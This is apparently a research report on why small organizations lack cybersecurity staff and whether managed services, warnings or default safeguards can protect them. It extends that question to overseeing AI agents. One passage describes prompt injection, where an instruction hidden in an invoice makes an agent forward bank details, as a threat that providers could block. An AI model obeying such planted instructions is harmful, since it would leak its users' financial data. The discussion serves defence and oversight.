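Another trend disappeared when the Forum revised its figures. The 2024 edition warned that organizations with just enough resilience were vanishing, because their share had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The 2026 edition puts the 2024 share at 63%, which would mean the group had hardly shrunk.

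Every edition since 2024 has found small organizations worse off than large ones, but the series cannot show whether the gap is growing. Insurance is a better indicator than a self-rating, because an organization either has a policy or does not. In the 2024 edition, 25% of the smallest organizations and 75% of the largest had cyber insurance. Small organizations may go without because of the price or because they have less to lose, so insurance is also only a rough guide to capacity.

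### How to calculate a workforce gap

For years ISC2, a nonprofit that trains and certifies security professionals, estimated how many more of them the world needed. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains the calculation:

workforce gap = professionals that organizations need, according to survey respondents − professionals now working

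If a security team of six thinks that protecting their employer properly would take ten people, the gap is four, even if the employer hasn't advertised any jobs. A vacancy exists only when an employer has decided to hire someone and set aside the money. The survey method can also miss need, since a firm with no security staff may have nobody to answer the questions.

The World Economic Forum reported estimates of the worldwide cybersecurity staffing gap that ranged from 2.8 million to 4.8 million people. ISC2 estimated the 2024 workforce at 5.5 million, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*. To close a gap of 4.8 million, the workforce would have to grow by 87%.

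Employers were trying to hire on a much smaller scale. The workforce grew 0.1% in 2024, down from 8.7% the year before, although 67% of ISC2's respondents reported a staff shortage. ASIS International cites LinkedIn data showing that new security job postings were declining in many countries, including the United States, Singapore and France.

In 2025 ISC2 did not publish an estimate, for the first time according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. ISC2 said respondents now considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff. Of 16,029 practitioners and managers, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. The share who thought their team had the right number of people rose from 30% to 34%. ISC2 earns money from training, so it benefits from the conclusion that existing staff need more training.

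### Too few specialists or too little money

An organization may lack a specialist because none is available or because it cannot pay for one. In ISC2's 2025 study, 30% of respondents attributed their team's missing skills to being unable to find the right people, 29% to a budget too small to hire enough people, and 10% to being unable to afford the suitable people they found. Respondents could give several reasons, so between 29% and 39% cited a lack of money, making it at least about as common an obstacle as scarcity. A year earlier, lack of budget had become the most common explanation for staff shortages, at 39%.

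Pay rises were also smaller than one would expect if employers were competing hard for scarce staff. A fifth of ISC2's respondents had received no rise in the past year, and 57% had received between 1% and 9%. This is weak evidence without a comparison to other occupations, but it is consistent with many employers wanting more security staff and few having the budget.

Layoffs in security teams affected 32% of organizations with at least 10,000 employees and 17% of those with fewer than 100. Hiring freezes affected 49% of the largest organizations and 28% of the smallest. The layoffs show that some trained people are available. The lower rates at small organizations don't mean that they are better supplied, because they have fewer security staff to lay off.

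A 38-person firm may still be unable to hire a specialist laid off by a bank, because it might need only a few hours of the work each month. In the 2024 edition of the Forum's survey, 36% of the largest organizations and 21% of the smallest said they planned to fill their skills gaps by recruiting experienced professionals. Among the smallest, 15% expected employees to learn the skills on their own, compared with 4% of the largest.

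The right remedy depends on whether organizations lack the money to hire or there are too few trained people. If trained people are looking for work, a grant could let a small employer hire one. If every specialist already has a job, the same grant mostly moves a specialist from one employer to another, and only more training adds capacity. The regional figures don't show which problem is more common in Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. Training would do less for those regions if many graduates moved abroad or worked remotely for foreign companies.

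Some organizations might not hire security staff even if they could afford them. The World Economic Forum's *5 causes of cyber inequity and the systemic risk it creates* (2024) lists low priority, inexperience, weak regulation and poor connectivity alongside cost. The Forum's 2025 edition rates finance the most advanced sector and credits this largely to rules that require firms to invest in security.

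### Confidence in national readiness

The Forum also asks people how well prepared their country is for a major attack on critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. In the 2026 edition, 84% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa were confident in their country's preparedness, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. These figures measure confidence, which may not match actual readiness.

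Several other results suggest that confidence does not closely match actual readiness. North Americans were about as confident as respondents in sub-Saharan Africa, at 38% and 37%, though chief executives in the two regions gave very different answers about skills. In the Middle East and North Africa, half of the chief executives thought their workforce lacked needed skills. The share of North Americans who were not confident rose from 15% in the 2025 edition to 32% in the next. Actual readiness is unlikely to have worsened that much in a year, so the change probably reflects the political mood or a different set of respondents.

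The World Economic Forum thanks Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority, among other organizations, for contributing to the survey. If the authority helped recruit respondents, many respondents in the region may work for the government or closely with it. People may also hesitate to criticize their government's preparations. Neither possibility means that the region is badly prepared, and some of its governments have invested heavily in security.

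Drills provide better evidence because participants have to show what they can do. India's computer emergency response team ran drills with 40 cooperative banks over eight months and scored how well they could anticipate, withstand, recover from and learn from attacks. In an account published by the World Economic Forum, the team's director, Sanjay Bahl, reports a significant improvement. Bahl was assessing his own organization's program, but a repeated drill at least tests the same banks on the same tasks. Country indices that score laws and institutions have a different weakness, since a government can adopt a security strategy without the staff to carry it out.

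The results on national confidence are also a reason for caution about the resilience ratings, because both are self-assessments. The regional skills figures are probably more reliable than either, since they come from a more concrete question about missing staff.

### AI as a substitute for security staff

If AI can do the work of scarce security staff, the staffing gap may matter less, both for security and for the oversight of agents. Estimates of how many organizations use AI for security vary widely. The World Economic Forum puts the share at 77%. Among ISC2's respondents, 28% had built AI tools into their security operations, another 19% were testing them and 22% were evaluating them. The Forum counted any AI-enabled tool used for security, and the most common use, at 52%, was detecting phishing and other email threats. An organization that buys an email filter containing AI would therefore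 count as an adopter even if its security team works as it did before.

In ISC2's study, 63% of teams that use these tools reported a significant boost to productivity, while 21% saw no meaningful effect. The 2025 edition of the Forum's report describes one way the tools save labor in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. Junior analysts on these teams sort through alarms to find the real ones. Language models explain the technical data in plain words, which shortens that work and could let less specialized people do it.

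But higher productivity helps most where there is already a team. If AI doubles what each analyst can do, a bank with ten analysts gains the equivalent of ten more, and a firm with none gains nothing. To help that firm, the software would have to work with almost no specialist attention.

Such software was not yet common when the surveys took place. 54% of the Forum's respondents said a lack of knowledge or skills held back their use of AI for security, and 41% named the need for a person to validate the AI's responses. Larger companies also used AI for security more than smaller companies, governments and nongovernmental organizations did, which fits the idea of a security poverty line.

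AI also creates security work. In ISC2's survey, 40% of respondents had seen attackers use AI to improve their attempts to trick employees. AI was the skill security teams most often lacked, at 41%, and 73% of respondents expected it to create a need for more specialized skills. Security professionals have an interest in believing that AI won't replace them, so that forecast deserves less weight than their reports of how the tools perform now.

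Both surveys date from the second half of 2025, and models have since become much better at long technical tasks, so the surveys are poor evidence of how much security labor AI could replace today. The obstacles they found may persist, because even with a better model, a small organization still needs someone to choose it, connect it and decide what it may do unsupervised.

### What carries over to agents

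Overseeing AI agents requires some of the same scarce specialists as cybersecurity. The World Economic Forum found that specialists in identity and access management, who decide which people and programs can reach which data, are among the three roles in shortest supply. An organization that cannot find someone to manage its employees' accounts will also struggle to staff this work for its agents.

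Agents also add to the work of teams that are already stretched. In ISC2's study, 32% of respondents felt overworked because of shortages, and 21% blamed their team's missing skills partly on IT departments that adopted new technology before the organization had the skills to secure it. People worry that the same thing will happen with agents, and it happened here in organizations that have security staff.

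However, organizations can sometimes catch up quickly. The share with a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in the Forum's 2025 edition to 64% in the next. The two editions surveyed different respondents, and 24% checked each tool only once, which would miss problems that later updates introduce. Even so, the increase suggests that many organizations can add a basic check within a year.

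The comparison is weaker for mistakes like the Hong Kong mailing, which only someone who knows the firm's rules can recognize. Overseeing agents requires that knowledge as well as security skills, so the gap in oversight could be wider than the gap in security staff. It could also be narrower at small firms whose staff know their clients well.

Security staff also face attackers who keep changing their methods, so staff need increasing skill. An agent's accidental mistakes are easier to guard against, sometimes with a fixed rule such as the simulation's check on recipients. If the danger is accidents rather than hijacking, a small firm may need a specialist for a few days instead of permanently.

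The theory of the weakest link implies that large organizations have a stake in their smaller partners' security, and some act on it. At a Forum meeting in October 2025, 34% of the experts polled said their organization gave smaller or poorer partners formal help, such as training or services, and another 31% said it gave informal help. People who attend a cybersecurity meeting probably work for unusually committed organizations, so the shares among all organizations are likely to be lower. Most small organizations will have to fill their skills gaps without such help. ISC2's respondents most often reported training existing staff, while 20% said their organization outsourced some of the work and 19% said it brought in outside service providers.

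## Managed security services: whether protection can be bought

An organization that cannot hire security staff can pay another company to monitor its systems and respond to security incidents. This is called a managed security service. *MSS Market Analysis* (Banica, Burston and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, defines the term more broadly to include audits, consulting and staff training, and lists 16 kinds of service. The closest to overseeing AI agents is managed detection and response, in which the provider watches a customer's systems day and night and acts when it finds an attack.

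### From signing to incident

Suppose the Hong Kong asset manager buys this service. The provider starts by listing the firm's computers, accounts and cloud services. It then installs a monitoring program on every computer and connects the email system and file store, so that logs from all of them reach its security operations center. For the first few weeks, analysts learn what is normal at the firm, such as one partner logging in from Singapore every month, and adjust the alarms to match. After that, software sorts the incoming records and passes the suspicious ones to an analyst.

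If a laptop starts encrypting files at 2 a.m., a common sign of ransomware, the contract determines what the security provider's analyst can do. Some contracts let the analyst cut the laptop off from the network at once. Under others, the analyst can only phone the customer and give advice, and if nobody answers, the encryption continues until morning. A firm with no night staff therefore gets much less from a provider that only advises.

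Even when the provider can act, the customer still has much of the work to do. It has to tell the provider whom to call and what it may switch off, decide how long the business can manage without a system, and inform clients and the regulator. Among the buyers Banica and colleagues surveyed, 86% did not outsource risk management, but most of those buyers were large and had staff for it.

Small customers have often not prepared for their own part in responding to an incident. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 44% of micro businesses, which have fewer than 10 employees, had an external security provider. Only 21% of all micro businesses had a formal incident response plan, so at least half of those with a provider had no such plan.

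### General IT providers and security specialists

Most small firms deal with a general IT provider before they deal with a security specialist. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit that advises small businesses, compares an IT consultant to a handyman who sets up the Wi-Fi, creates user accounts, installs software and tests the backups. A managed service provider does similar work under a continuing contract and is usually a small company itself. A security specialist employs analysts whose only job is to look for attacks. Many IT providers resell a specialist's service, so a customer may have both without knowing it.

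Surveys tend to count all of these as outside security help, although many of the providers probably do no monitoring. In DSIT's survey, 48% of businesses had an external security provider, but only 32% had used security monitoring tools in the past year, so at least a third of the businesses with a provider did not report using such tools.

The same gap appears in Spain. In a 2019 survey by INE, the national statistics institute, 67% of firms with 10 to 49 employees had outside providers handle their security, but only 37% kept logs for analyzing security incidents. More than four in ten of the small firms with an outside provider must therefore have kept no such logs, and without logs an analyst has little to examine. Some respondents may not have known what their provider records, but a customer that does not know whether anyone is monitoring its systems will struggle to ask for monitoring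 of its agents.

### Who buys

The British figures are the most useful because they come from a random sample that includes the smallest businesses (DSIT, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*). *Cyber security and cybercrime challenges of Canadian businesses, 2017*, by Bilodeau, Lari and Uhrbach, gives older figures for Canada.

| Share of businesses using outside security help | Under 10 employees | 10 to 49 | 50 to 249 | 250 or more |
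|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2025: has an external provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Spain, 2019: outside providers handle security | Not covered | 67% | 67% | 65% |
| Canada, 2017: uses consultants or contractors | Not covered | 33% | 45% | 38% |

The questions differ too much between countries to compare their results. Within both Britain and Canada, medium-sized firms buy the most. The fixed-cost explanation predicts this, because the largest firms can afford their own staff, the smallest often go without, and those in between share a provider. The drop among large British firms is too big to be due to chance, even though only 155 of them answered.

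Spain does not show this pattern, but its large and small firms use providers for different purposes. Employees handled security at 81% of the large firms and 35% of the small ones. Combined with the share using providers, this means at least 46% of the large firms had both, so an employee could check the provider's work. Among small firms, the two shares add up to barely more than 100%, which suggests that many had a provider instead of employees doing security work.

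Canadian firms seem to be moving in the same direction. Statistics Canada reports that the share of businesses with cybersecurity employees fell from 61% in 2021 to 50% in 2023. Of those without any, 47% said this was because they used consultants or contractors. Businesses spent C$1.9 billion on outside help in 2023, compared with about C$1 billion in 2019. In Britain, the share of micro businesses with a provider rose from 39% to 44% in a year.

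Nonprofits lag behind. Only 25% of British charities have an external provider, little more than half the share among businesses.

Much less is known about buyers in poorer countries, though there is some evidence on sellers. In Brazil, Cetic.br's *TIC Provedores 2024*, a survey of internet providers, found that 32% sold digital security services, up from 24% two years earlier. Local providers already have contracts with businesses such as bakeries and clinics, so they could reach customers that a security specialist in São Paulo would not. But the category is broad, and a provider that sells antivirus software may not employ anyone to monitor alerts.

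Even in Europe, many customers depend on foreign companies. Of the suppliers in the ENISA study, 38% were under EU control, 51% had an EU office but were controlled from elsewhere, and 11% were not established in the EU. ENISA approached about 800 organizations, but its sample included only 38 suppliers and 30 buyers.

### What small firms can pay

Specialists usually quote a price only after asking about the customer's size and systems, so public prices are scarce. Firms' total security spending gives a rough ceiling on what they pay for these services. According to Statistics Canada, small businesses (10 to 49 employees) spent an average of C$19,000 on preventing and detecting incidents in 2021, up from C$10,000 in 2019. Medium-sized businesses spent C$83,000 and large ones C$1,008,000.

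The around-the-clock desk in the earlier example costs $500,000 a year, which is more than half of the average large firm's security budget and more than smaller firms can afford. Sharing the desk cuts the cost of overseeing 10 agents to between $22,500 and $27,000, but the average small Canadian firm spent only about US$15,000, at the exchange rate of the time, on all its security. The example's costs are invented, but they show that a service has to be very standardized before a small firm can afford it. The typical firm also spends less than these averages, because a few heavy spenders pull them up.

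Many small firms could afford more protection but may reasonably decide against it. In DSIT's survey, businesses estimated the cost of their most disruptive breach, and the median was £0. Among micro and small businesses that had a breach, only about 5% put the cost at £4,000 or more. Fewer than half had a breach, so the chance of such a loss is about 2% a year. A service that cost £4,000 a year and prevented all such losses would pay for itself only if they averaged at least £200,000.

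DSIT cautions that the survey does not fully capture rare, very expensive incidents. It also misses firms that an attack has put out of business. The estimates cover the business's own costs, so they leave out most of the harm to customers and partners.

### Evidence that the services work

The most dramatic evidence comes from Sophos, the company Levy leads, which sells these services. In 2025 it reported that insurance claims by organizations using managed detection and response averaged $75,000, compared with $3 million for those that relied on protective software alone. Monitoring may account for some of that 40-fold difference, because stopping ransomware on one laptop is far cheaper than rebuilding a network. But organizations that buy monitoring probably also have better backups and more attentive managers. The averages also leave out organizations that never had to make a claim.

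MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, has tested the services more directly. In 2024 it staged attacks against 11 providers without telling them in advance which criminals or spies it would imitate. CrowdStrike's service took four minutes on average to detect the activity. But the providers knew a test was under way and had presumably assigned good analysts to it. The test also didn't cover what happens after the provider reports to the customer, when a small firm's difficulties tend to begin.

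Breach statistics cannot replace such tests. In Britain, 65% of medium-sized businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of micro businesses, even though medium-sized businesses are the most likely to have a provider, at 70%. Bigger firms receive more attacks, and firms with a provider notice more of them, so these figures do not show that providers cause breaches or fail to stop them. To isolate the effect of the service, a researcher would have to give it to a random selection of similar firms and compare their serious losses with those of the rest. Nobody appears to have published such a study of managed detection and response.

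Some providers have trouble measuring their own performance. In the ENISA study, 30% of suppliers but only 14% of buyers named a lack of tools for collecting and reporting performance data as a main challenge. This supports the view that security providers do not always know how good their product is.

### How buyers choose

The person choosing a provider for a small firm is rarely a specialist. The person most responsible for security was in an IT role at only 3% of British micro businesses, and at small businesses was most often an office manager. Businesses most often named an outside consultant or IT provider as a source of security information (27%), while 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's advisory body. Many firms therefore get advice on what security to buy from a company that may be selling it.

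Few firms check on their provider after signing a contract. Only 22% of small British businesses review the security risks that their immediate suppliers pose, while 64% have an external provider. This means at least 65% of those with a provider do not review the risks from that provider.

Many larger buyers want to test a service's quality before they sign. In the ENISA study, 67% wanted a proof of concept, meaning a trial on their own systems. No supplier named this as a requirement, though a figure of exactly zero may mean that ENISA did not offer suppliers that answer. A trial of a few weeks would show whether the service connects properly and how many false alarms it raises, but probably not whether the provider catches real attacks, because a small firm might not be attacked in that time.

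The EU is preparing a certificate that could spare buyers some of this checking. The European Commission proposed the legal basis after warning that inconsistent national certificates were splitting the market. The law took effect in February 2025, and the Commission asked for a scheme that April. ENISA set up an expert group in October, and in July 2026 it published the *Draft candidate EUMSS Scheme v1.1 for Public Review* (2026). The public could comment until September 13.

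ENISA's *Have your say on the certification of EU Managed Security Services* describes a certification scheme in which every certified provider would have to meet the same baseline requirements for designing the service securely, installing and changing it, keeping it available, running it day to day, and improving it. Each type of service would also have its own requirements. The scheme has three levels of assurance: basic, substantial and high.

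So far, ENISA's draft certification scheme has specific requirements only for incident response, the help a customer gets once an attack is under way. An office manager comparing monitoring services would learn little from it about which one notices attacks soonest. The first providers to need the certificate will be those in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of companies that governments can call on in a major incident. They will have two years to get it once the scheme is in place. The scheme's legal basis may also change, since a document from Estonia's government office, the Riigikantselei, lists a Commission proposal to replace the whole Cybersecurity Act, under which ENISA drew up the scheme.

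A certificate would be most useful to small firms if the local IT companies they already use could afford it. If only big specialists can afford it, small firms will have to choose between keeping an uncertified company that knows their systems and hiring a certified one that doesn't.

### When the provider fails

On July 2, 2021, the criminal group REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, an American company that makes software that IT providers use to manage their clients' computers remotely. The group exploited a flaw in the software to send those computers ransomware disguised as a routine update. Dutch researchers had reported the flaw to Kaseya in April, and the company was still working on a fix.

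By Kaseya's account, the attackers directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers but through them reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses, or up to about 25 for each provider. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had no contract with Kaseya but depended on a supplier that used Kaseya's software. Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 stores because its cash registers stopped working.

The damage could have been far worse, since the attack reached fewer than one in 500 of the 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses that Kaseya estimated its customers looked after. Within hours, Kaseya shut down its own hosted service and told customers to switch off their servers, which shows that a central supplier can act quickly for many small firms at once. But a small IT provider whose clients all lost their files on the same Friday could not help them all at the same time.

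On July 19, 2024, a month after the MITRE results came out, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the security software on its customers' Windows computers, causing an outage with no attacker involved. The update contained a rule with 21 input fields, but the program on the computers supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organizations.

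A buyer has to judge a vendor's detection and the safety of its updates separately, because very good detection in one month did not prevent a very bad update in the next. Repairing the damage also took local labor. On many machines, somebody had to restart the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand, a quick job that a shop still can't do if nobody there knows how.

A shared provider can still be the safer choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 firms each have a 5% chance of a serious incident per year when they handle their own security. About 50 will have one in a typical year. If a provider cuts each firm's chance to 1%, that falls to 10. If the provider itself also has a 1% chance each year of failing and taking down all 1,000 firms, this adds another 10 incidents a year on average, for a total of 20. The firms have fewer incidents on average, but about once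 a century they all fail on the same day, when nobody is free to help.

Such a failure is more serious with agents because the provider can act on them. A provider needs access to its customers' agents to stop them at night, and an intruder who took over that access could give instructions to all of them, while a false alarm could halt them all. Sending new rules to a few customers first limits how many a mistake affects, and CrowdStrike began doing this after the outage. A provider can also have permission to stop agents but not to instruct them, so an intruder could interrupt customers' work but not misuse their data.

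### Oversight of agents as a service

Small firms are already turning to their IT providers for help with AI. In June 2026 SC Media reported that managed service providers were taking on more responsibility for their clients' AI risks, often without clear frameworks for handling them. The clients have few security practices of their own for providers to build on. In Britain, 31% of businesses use AI, are adopting it or are considering it, and only 24% of those have any security practices for managing its risks.

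The market had no established product for overseeing AI agents in 2025. Banica and colleagues list 16 services, none of which is designed for this, though several cover parts of it. Identity and access management could give every agent its own account and only the access it needs. Managed data security includes tools that stop confidential files from leaving the organization. Companies such as Aembit and Strata Identity now sell access controls made for agents, but a small firm would still need a provider to run the software.

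A provider could handle part of what Koch and Wellbrock list as the minimum a small company needs to govern its agents. It could keep the register of agents, set permissions, store the audit trail, record changes to models and prompts, and operate the kill switch. These tasks are much the same for a dentist as for an asset manager. The list also includes a business owner for each agent, a statement of its purpose, a classification of the firm's data, and rules on when a person must approve an action. Somebody at the firm has to supply these, though a provider can help by asking the right questions.

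Providers are best suited to stopping known attacks, because they can use what they learn from one customer to protect the others. For example, a criminal might hide an instruction in an invoice to make an agent forward bank details. The provider can block this without knowing anything about the firm's business, because no customer wants its agent to obey instructions hidden in invoices.

The Hong Kong mailing is much harder for a provider to catch, because the agent used access its owner had given it. An analyst might notice that the agent had written to 220 people, a high number for a company of 38, and call the firm. But in other runs the agent wrote to far fewer people, and a quarterly mailing to 28 does not look suspicious to anyone who does not know that only 14 were eligible.

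Security teams have long faced a similar problem with insider threats, employees who misuse their authorized access. Buyers in the ENISA study ranked these very low among the threats they wanted managed services to reduce, even though tools against them exist. If buyers bring the same priorities to agents, they will pay for protection against hijacking but not against their agents' own mistakes.

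A provider can enforce a firm's rule once somebody has stated it, as with the simulation's check on recipients, but it has to collect, test and update each rule for a single customer. In the ENISA study, 86% of buyers required service agreements tailored to their operations, and 59% of suppliers listed this as a requirement. Those buyers were mostly large firms that can pay for tailoring, and a small firm is more likely to get the standard package.

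A small firm can limit what its agent is allowed to do instead of paying for more monitoring. Koch and Wellbrock describe a "read-first" agent, which searches and drafts but cannot change or send anything, and a "prepare-and-approve" agent, which prepares each email or booking for a person to confirm. A provider could make one of these the default for all its small customers. The mailing would then have waited for approval, but the person approving it would have had to check the recipients to stop it.

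### Will the market reach small customers?

The best reason to expect the market to close the gap is that most small firms in countries like Britain and Spain already have a provider that holds their passwords, knows their software and bills them every month. That provider can add agents to its service without having to find the customer or study its systems from scratch. In the earlier cost example, learning a customer's rules cost $20,000. If an existing provider could do it for $5,000 and shared the staffed desk among 1,000 customers, a firm with 10 agents would pay $7,500 a year instead of $22,500.

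AI should lower the cost further. For instance, a provider could use a model to gather a firm's rules from its office manager and turn them into checks. Competition would lead providers to pass these savings on to customers. Use of outside security help has risen among British micro businesses, which suggests that demand can grow even among the smallest firms.

The case against relying on bought protection is that cybersecurity providers, after decades of selling, still have not reached many small organizations. More than half of British micro businesses and three-quarters of British charities have no external provider, even though Britain is rich and has plenty of suppliers. Even $7,500 would be half of what the average small Canadian firm spent on security in 2021. Providers also lack skilled staff. In the ENISA study, 51% of suppliers named a lack of internal skills as a main challenge,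 almost the same share as among buyers. With too few analysts, providers have a strong incentive to favor the customers who pay the most.

Money may not be enough either. Koch and Wellbrock cite research on industrial companies that built advanced agents but did not use them, because they could verify the agents' output only by having a person look at it. If outside verification had been easy to buy, these companies would have been obvious customers.

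The two cases partly concern different customers and different work. An accounting firm in Leeds with 30 employees and an IT contract will probably be able to buy an agent register, access limits and attack monitoring within a few years, at a price it can afford. The evidence gives much less reason to expect this for a village charity, or for a business in a country where the only local supplier is an internet company selling antivirus software. The accounting firm will still need someone who can tell the provider which clients its agent may write to.

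## Field trials: whether free or automatic protection reaches those who lack staff

A village charity that never hires a security provider could still be protected if its suppliers switched safeguards on for it, or if a public body helped it for free. Web security has good evidence on both, because researchers can scan millions of sites from outside, warn some of the owners and scan again. The benefit of any such measure depends on its reach as well as its strength. If all organizations face the same risk, then:

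overall reduction in harm = share of organizations reached × reduction among those reached

### Warnings that owners have to act on

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, scanned about 1.3 million German websites. On 12.7% of them, the visitor-counting service Google Analytics was collecting full internet addresses, which a German court had ruled unlawful. In a randomized trial on 4,754 of these sites, 56.6% of the owners who received a warning made the simple fix, compared with 9.2% of those who received none.

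How owners were warned made a large difference. Emails from computer scientists about visitors' privacy led 33.9% of owners to act, while letters from a university law group about breaking the law led 76.3% to act. By mistake, all of the law group's reminder letters mentioned fines, which makes its different messages harder to compare. Letters are hard to send in bulk because finding an owner's contact details took 75 seconds per site. At that rate, finding them for all of the roughly 165,000 misconfigured sites would take about 3,400 hours.

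Warnings also helped in other trials, but by widely varying amounts. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), 52.0% of those sent a plain warning fixed leaks of technical information from their websites, compared with 4.3% of those sent none. The rate was 45.3% when the warning also described how an attacker could use the leak. *The (Un)usual Suspects* (Hellenthal, Gotsche and colleagues) cites an earlier trial in which warnings raised the repair rate only from 14% to 17%.

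In a trial reported in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026) emailed the owners of 581 German websites that criminals had hacked to secretly send visitors to fake pharmacies and casinos, and left 205 others as controls. Owners who got a warning fixed their sites sooner, but after eight weeks and two emails, 58% of the sites were still compromised. It made no clear difference whether the email came from a university, the company hosting the site or the government's emergency response team.

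Hennig and colleagues interviewed 42 owners who had failed to act on the message, and most had missed or dismissed it. Fourteen did not remember receiving it or said they never had, 11 took it for spam, and another 11 thought they had already solved the problem. At most eight described technical trouble, such as being unable to find the fault. People who agree to an interview may be unusual, but these answers suggest that lack of attention is often a bigger obstacle than lack of skill.

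Many owners also had little reason to care. Hellenthal and colleagues interviewed 19 owners of outdated sites and nine web professionals. Some owners placed little value on their site, and others had handed its upkeep to someone else, leaving it unclear who should update it. Owners saw a break-in as a risk to themselves and overlooked the danger to visitors. A charity that uses an agent to write to its donors could similarly overlook the danger to those donors.

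Warnings can work much better when they reach people whose job is to act on them. In *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation*, Mirian (2023) redesigned a university's notices so that system administrators had less work, and the share of flaws they patched rose from 3% to 78%.

Large operators may also account for most of the success of an international campaign described in *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024). Researchers warned about a flaw that lets outsiders change the records that direct traffic to a website, sending some warnings through 168 national response teams. By the end of the campaign, 98% of the vulnerable domains were repaired but only 54% of the vulnerable servers, so the repaired servers must have handled about 40 times as many domains on average as the unrepaired ones. The campaign had no control group, and some national teams were more effective than others. About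 2% of the teams replied that acting on the flaw was outside their mandate.

These trials also indicate what to expect from the free vulnerability scanning that the US cybersecurity agency CISA offers, because a scan produces a list of faults that somebody has to fix. Organizations that sign up for scans are probably more attentive than the average German website owner, so a high repair rate among them would not show that scanning works for everyone.

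### Encryption that arrives with the website

Encryption stops others on a network from reading or altering what passes between a visitor and a website. It requires a certificate, a file that proves who controls the site's address. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński et al., 2017) reports that some suppliers charged up to $80 a year for each site and that owners had to install the certificate by hand. In 2015 the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) began issuing free certificates through Let's Encrypt, a service that lets software request, install and renew them.

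ISRG (2025) reports that the share of web connections that were encrypted rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years. Small sites gained the most from the free certificates. In the first year, 98% of the domains using them were outside the million most popular, and within commercial hosting more than 90% were on cheap shared servers. Three companies (Shopify, OVH and the owner of WordPress.com) accounted for 47% of all domains with the free certificates. They switched encryption on for their customers, so a florist with a site on WordPress.com did not need to know what a certificate was.

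Let's Encrypt accounts for only part of the rise in encryption. Aertsen and colleagues describe a rush to encrypt after the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Aas and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, followed about 141,000 sites that remained popular from 2015 to 2019. The share without encryption fell from 44% to 14%, a drop of about 42,000 sites. By the end, about 30,000 of the sites used Let's Encrypt, so it directly supplied at most 72% of the newly encrypted ones. Its share was probably larger among obscure sites on shared servers, since their owners were the least likely to pay for certificates.

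The service also spread beyond the United States. It supplied 72% of the valid certificates for Brazil's .br domain, compared with about half for .com. Its share for Iran's domain was near 100%, because few other suppliers would issue certificates there. Even so, by ISRG's figures, encryption has stayed at around 80% worldwide since about 2020, while the United States is close to 95%. ISRG thinks much of the remaining unencrypted traffic may be on organizations' internal sites but does not know.

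Google (2025) reports a similar plateau in its Chrome browser and concludes that the remaining risk would persist indefinitely if nothing were done. It decided to put pressure on sites through their visitors. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without encryption.

Encryption suits automation because every site needs the same thing, and software can check whether someone controls a web address. But a certificate doesn't show how a site behaves, so a hacked site that sends visitors to a fake pharmacy can still have a valid one.

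### Two-step login: free, default and required

Two-step login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. Microsoft first made it free for its business customers and later began turning it on by default, which comes close to a test of price against defaults. Microsoft (2023) reports that 0.7% of these customers' users had two-step login in 2017, when many customers had to pay for it. A year after it became free for everyone, the share was 1.8%. It passed 25% after Microsoft turned the feature on for new customers in 2019, and reached 37% once the company began doing the same for existing customers.

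| Service | Optional | On by default or required |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft business accounts | 0.7% of users, then 1.8% once free | More than 25%, then 37% |
| GitHub | 16.5% of active users | Nearly 95% of contributors whom GitHub told to enroll |
| Google accounts | Less than 10% of active Gmail accounts after seven years | Google enrolled more than 150 million people |

The "optional" figures for GitHub and Gmail come from Dark Reading's *GitHub to developers turn on 2FA or lose access*, and the later ones from GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) and Google's *Making you safer with 2SV*. The groups before and after differ somewhat. For example, GitHub's 95% covers only code contributors who received the order in 2023. The pandemic also pushed businesses toward two-step login, and Microsoft once put use at about 9% by a more generous measure, though use still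 rose about fourfold from that level to reach 37%.

Microsoft's default security settings were meant for organizations without security staff. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022) wrote that many companies had no security experts and often no IT team, so "there's no one to hear" the advice. Microsoft therefore turned the default on for existing customers who had never changed their security settings, and more than 94% of them kept it on.

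It is less certain how much safer this protection made them. Microsoft reports 80% fewer compromises among customers with the default than among those without it. But when Microsoft extended the default to existing customers, it started with those who had stopped using older login methods. It has separately linked switching off those methods to a 67% lower risk, so some of the 80% may reflect which customers got the default. Google reports that compromises fell by half among the people it enrolled. They didn't choose to enroll, so their own caution can't explain the drop, but the way Google selected the accounts might.

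A supplier that has to introduce a safeguard in stages anyway can settle such doubts with little extra work. It can choose at random which customers get the safeguard first, then compare their losses with those of customers still waiting.

Microsoft's customer retention rose by more than 5% when it required a second proof of identity for all its consumer accounts in 2013, partly because people who forgot their passwords could get back into their accounts more easily. Many of its own teams had expected users to hate the requirement, and other suppliers may also fear that strict defaults will drive customers away.

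### Automatic updates and the people who turn them off

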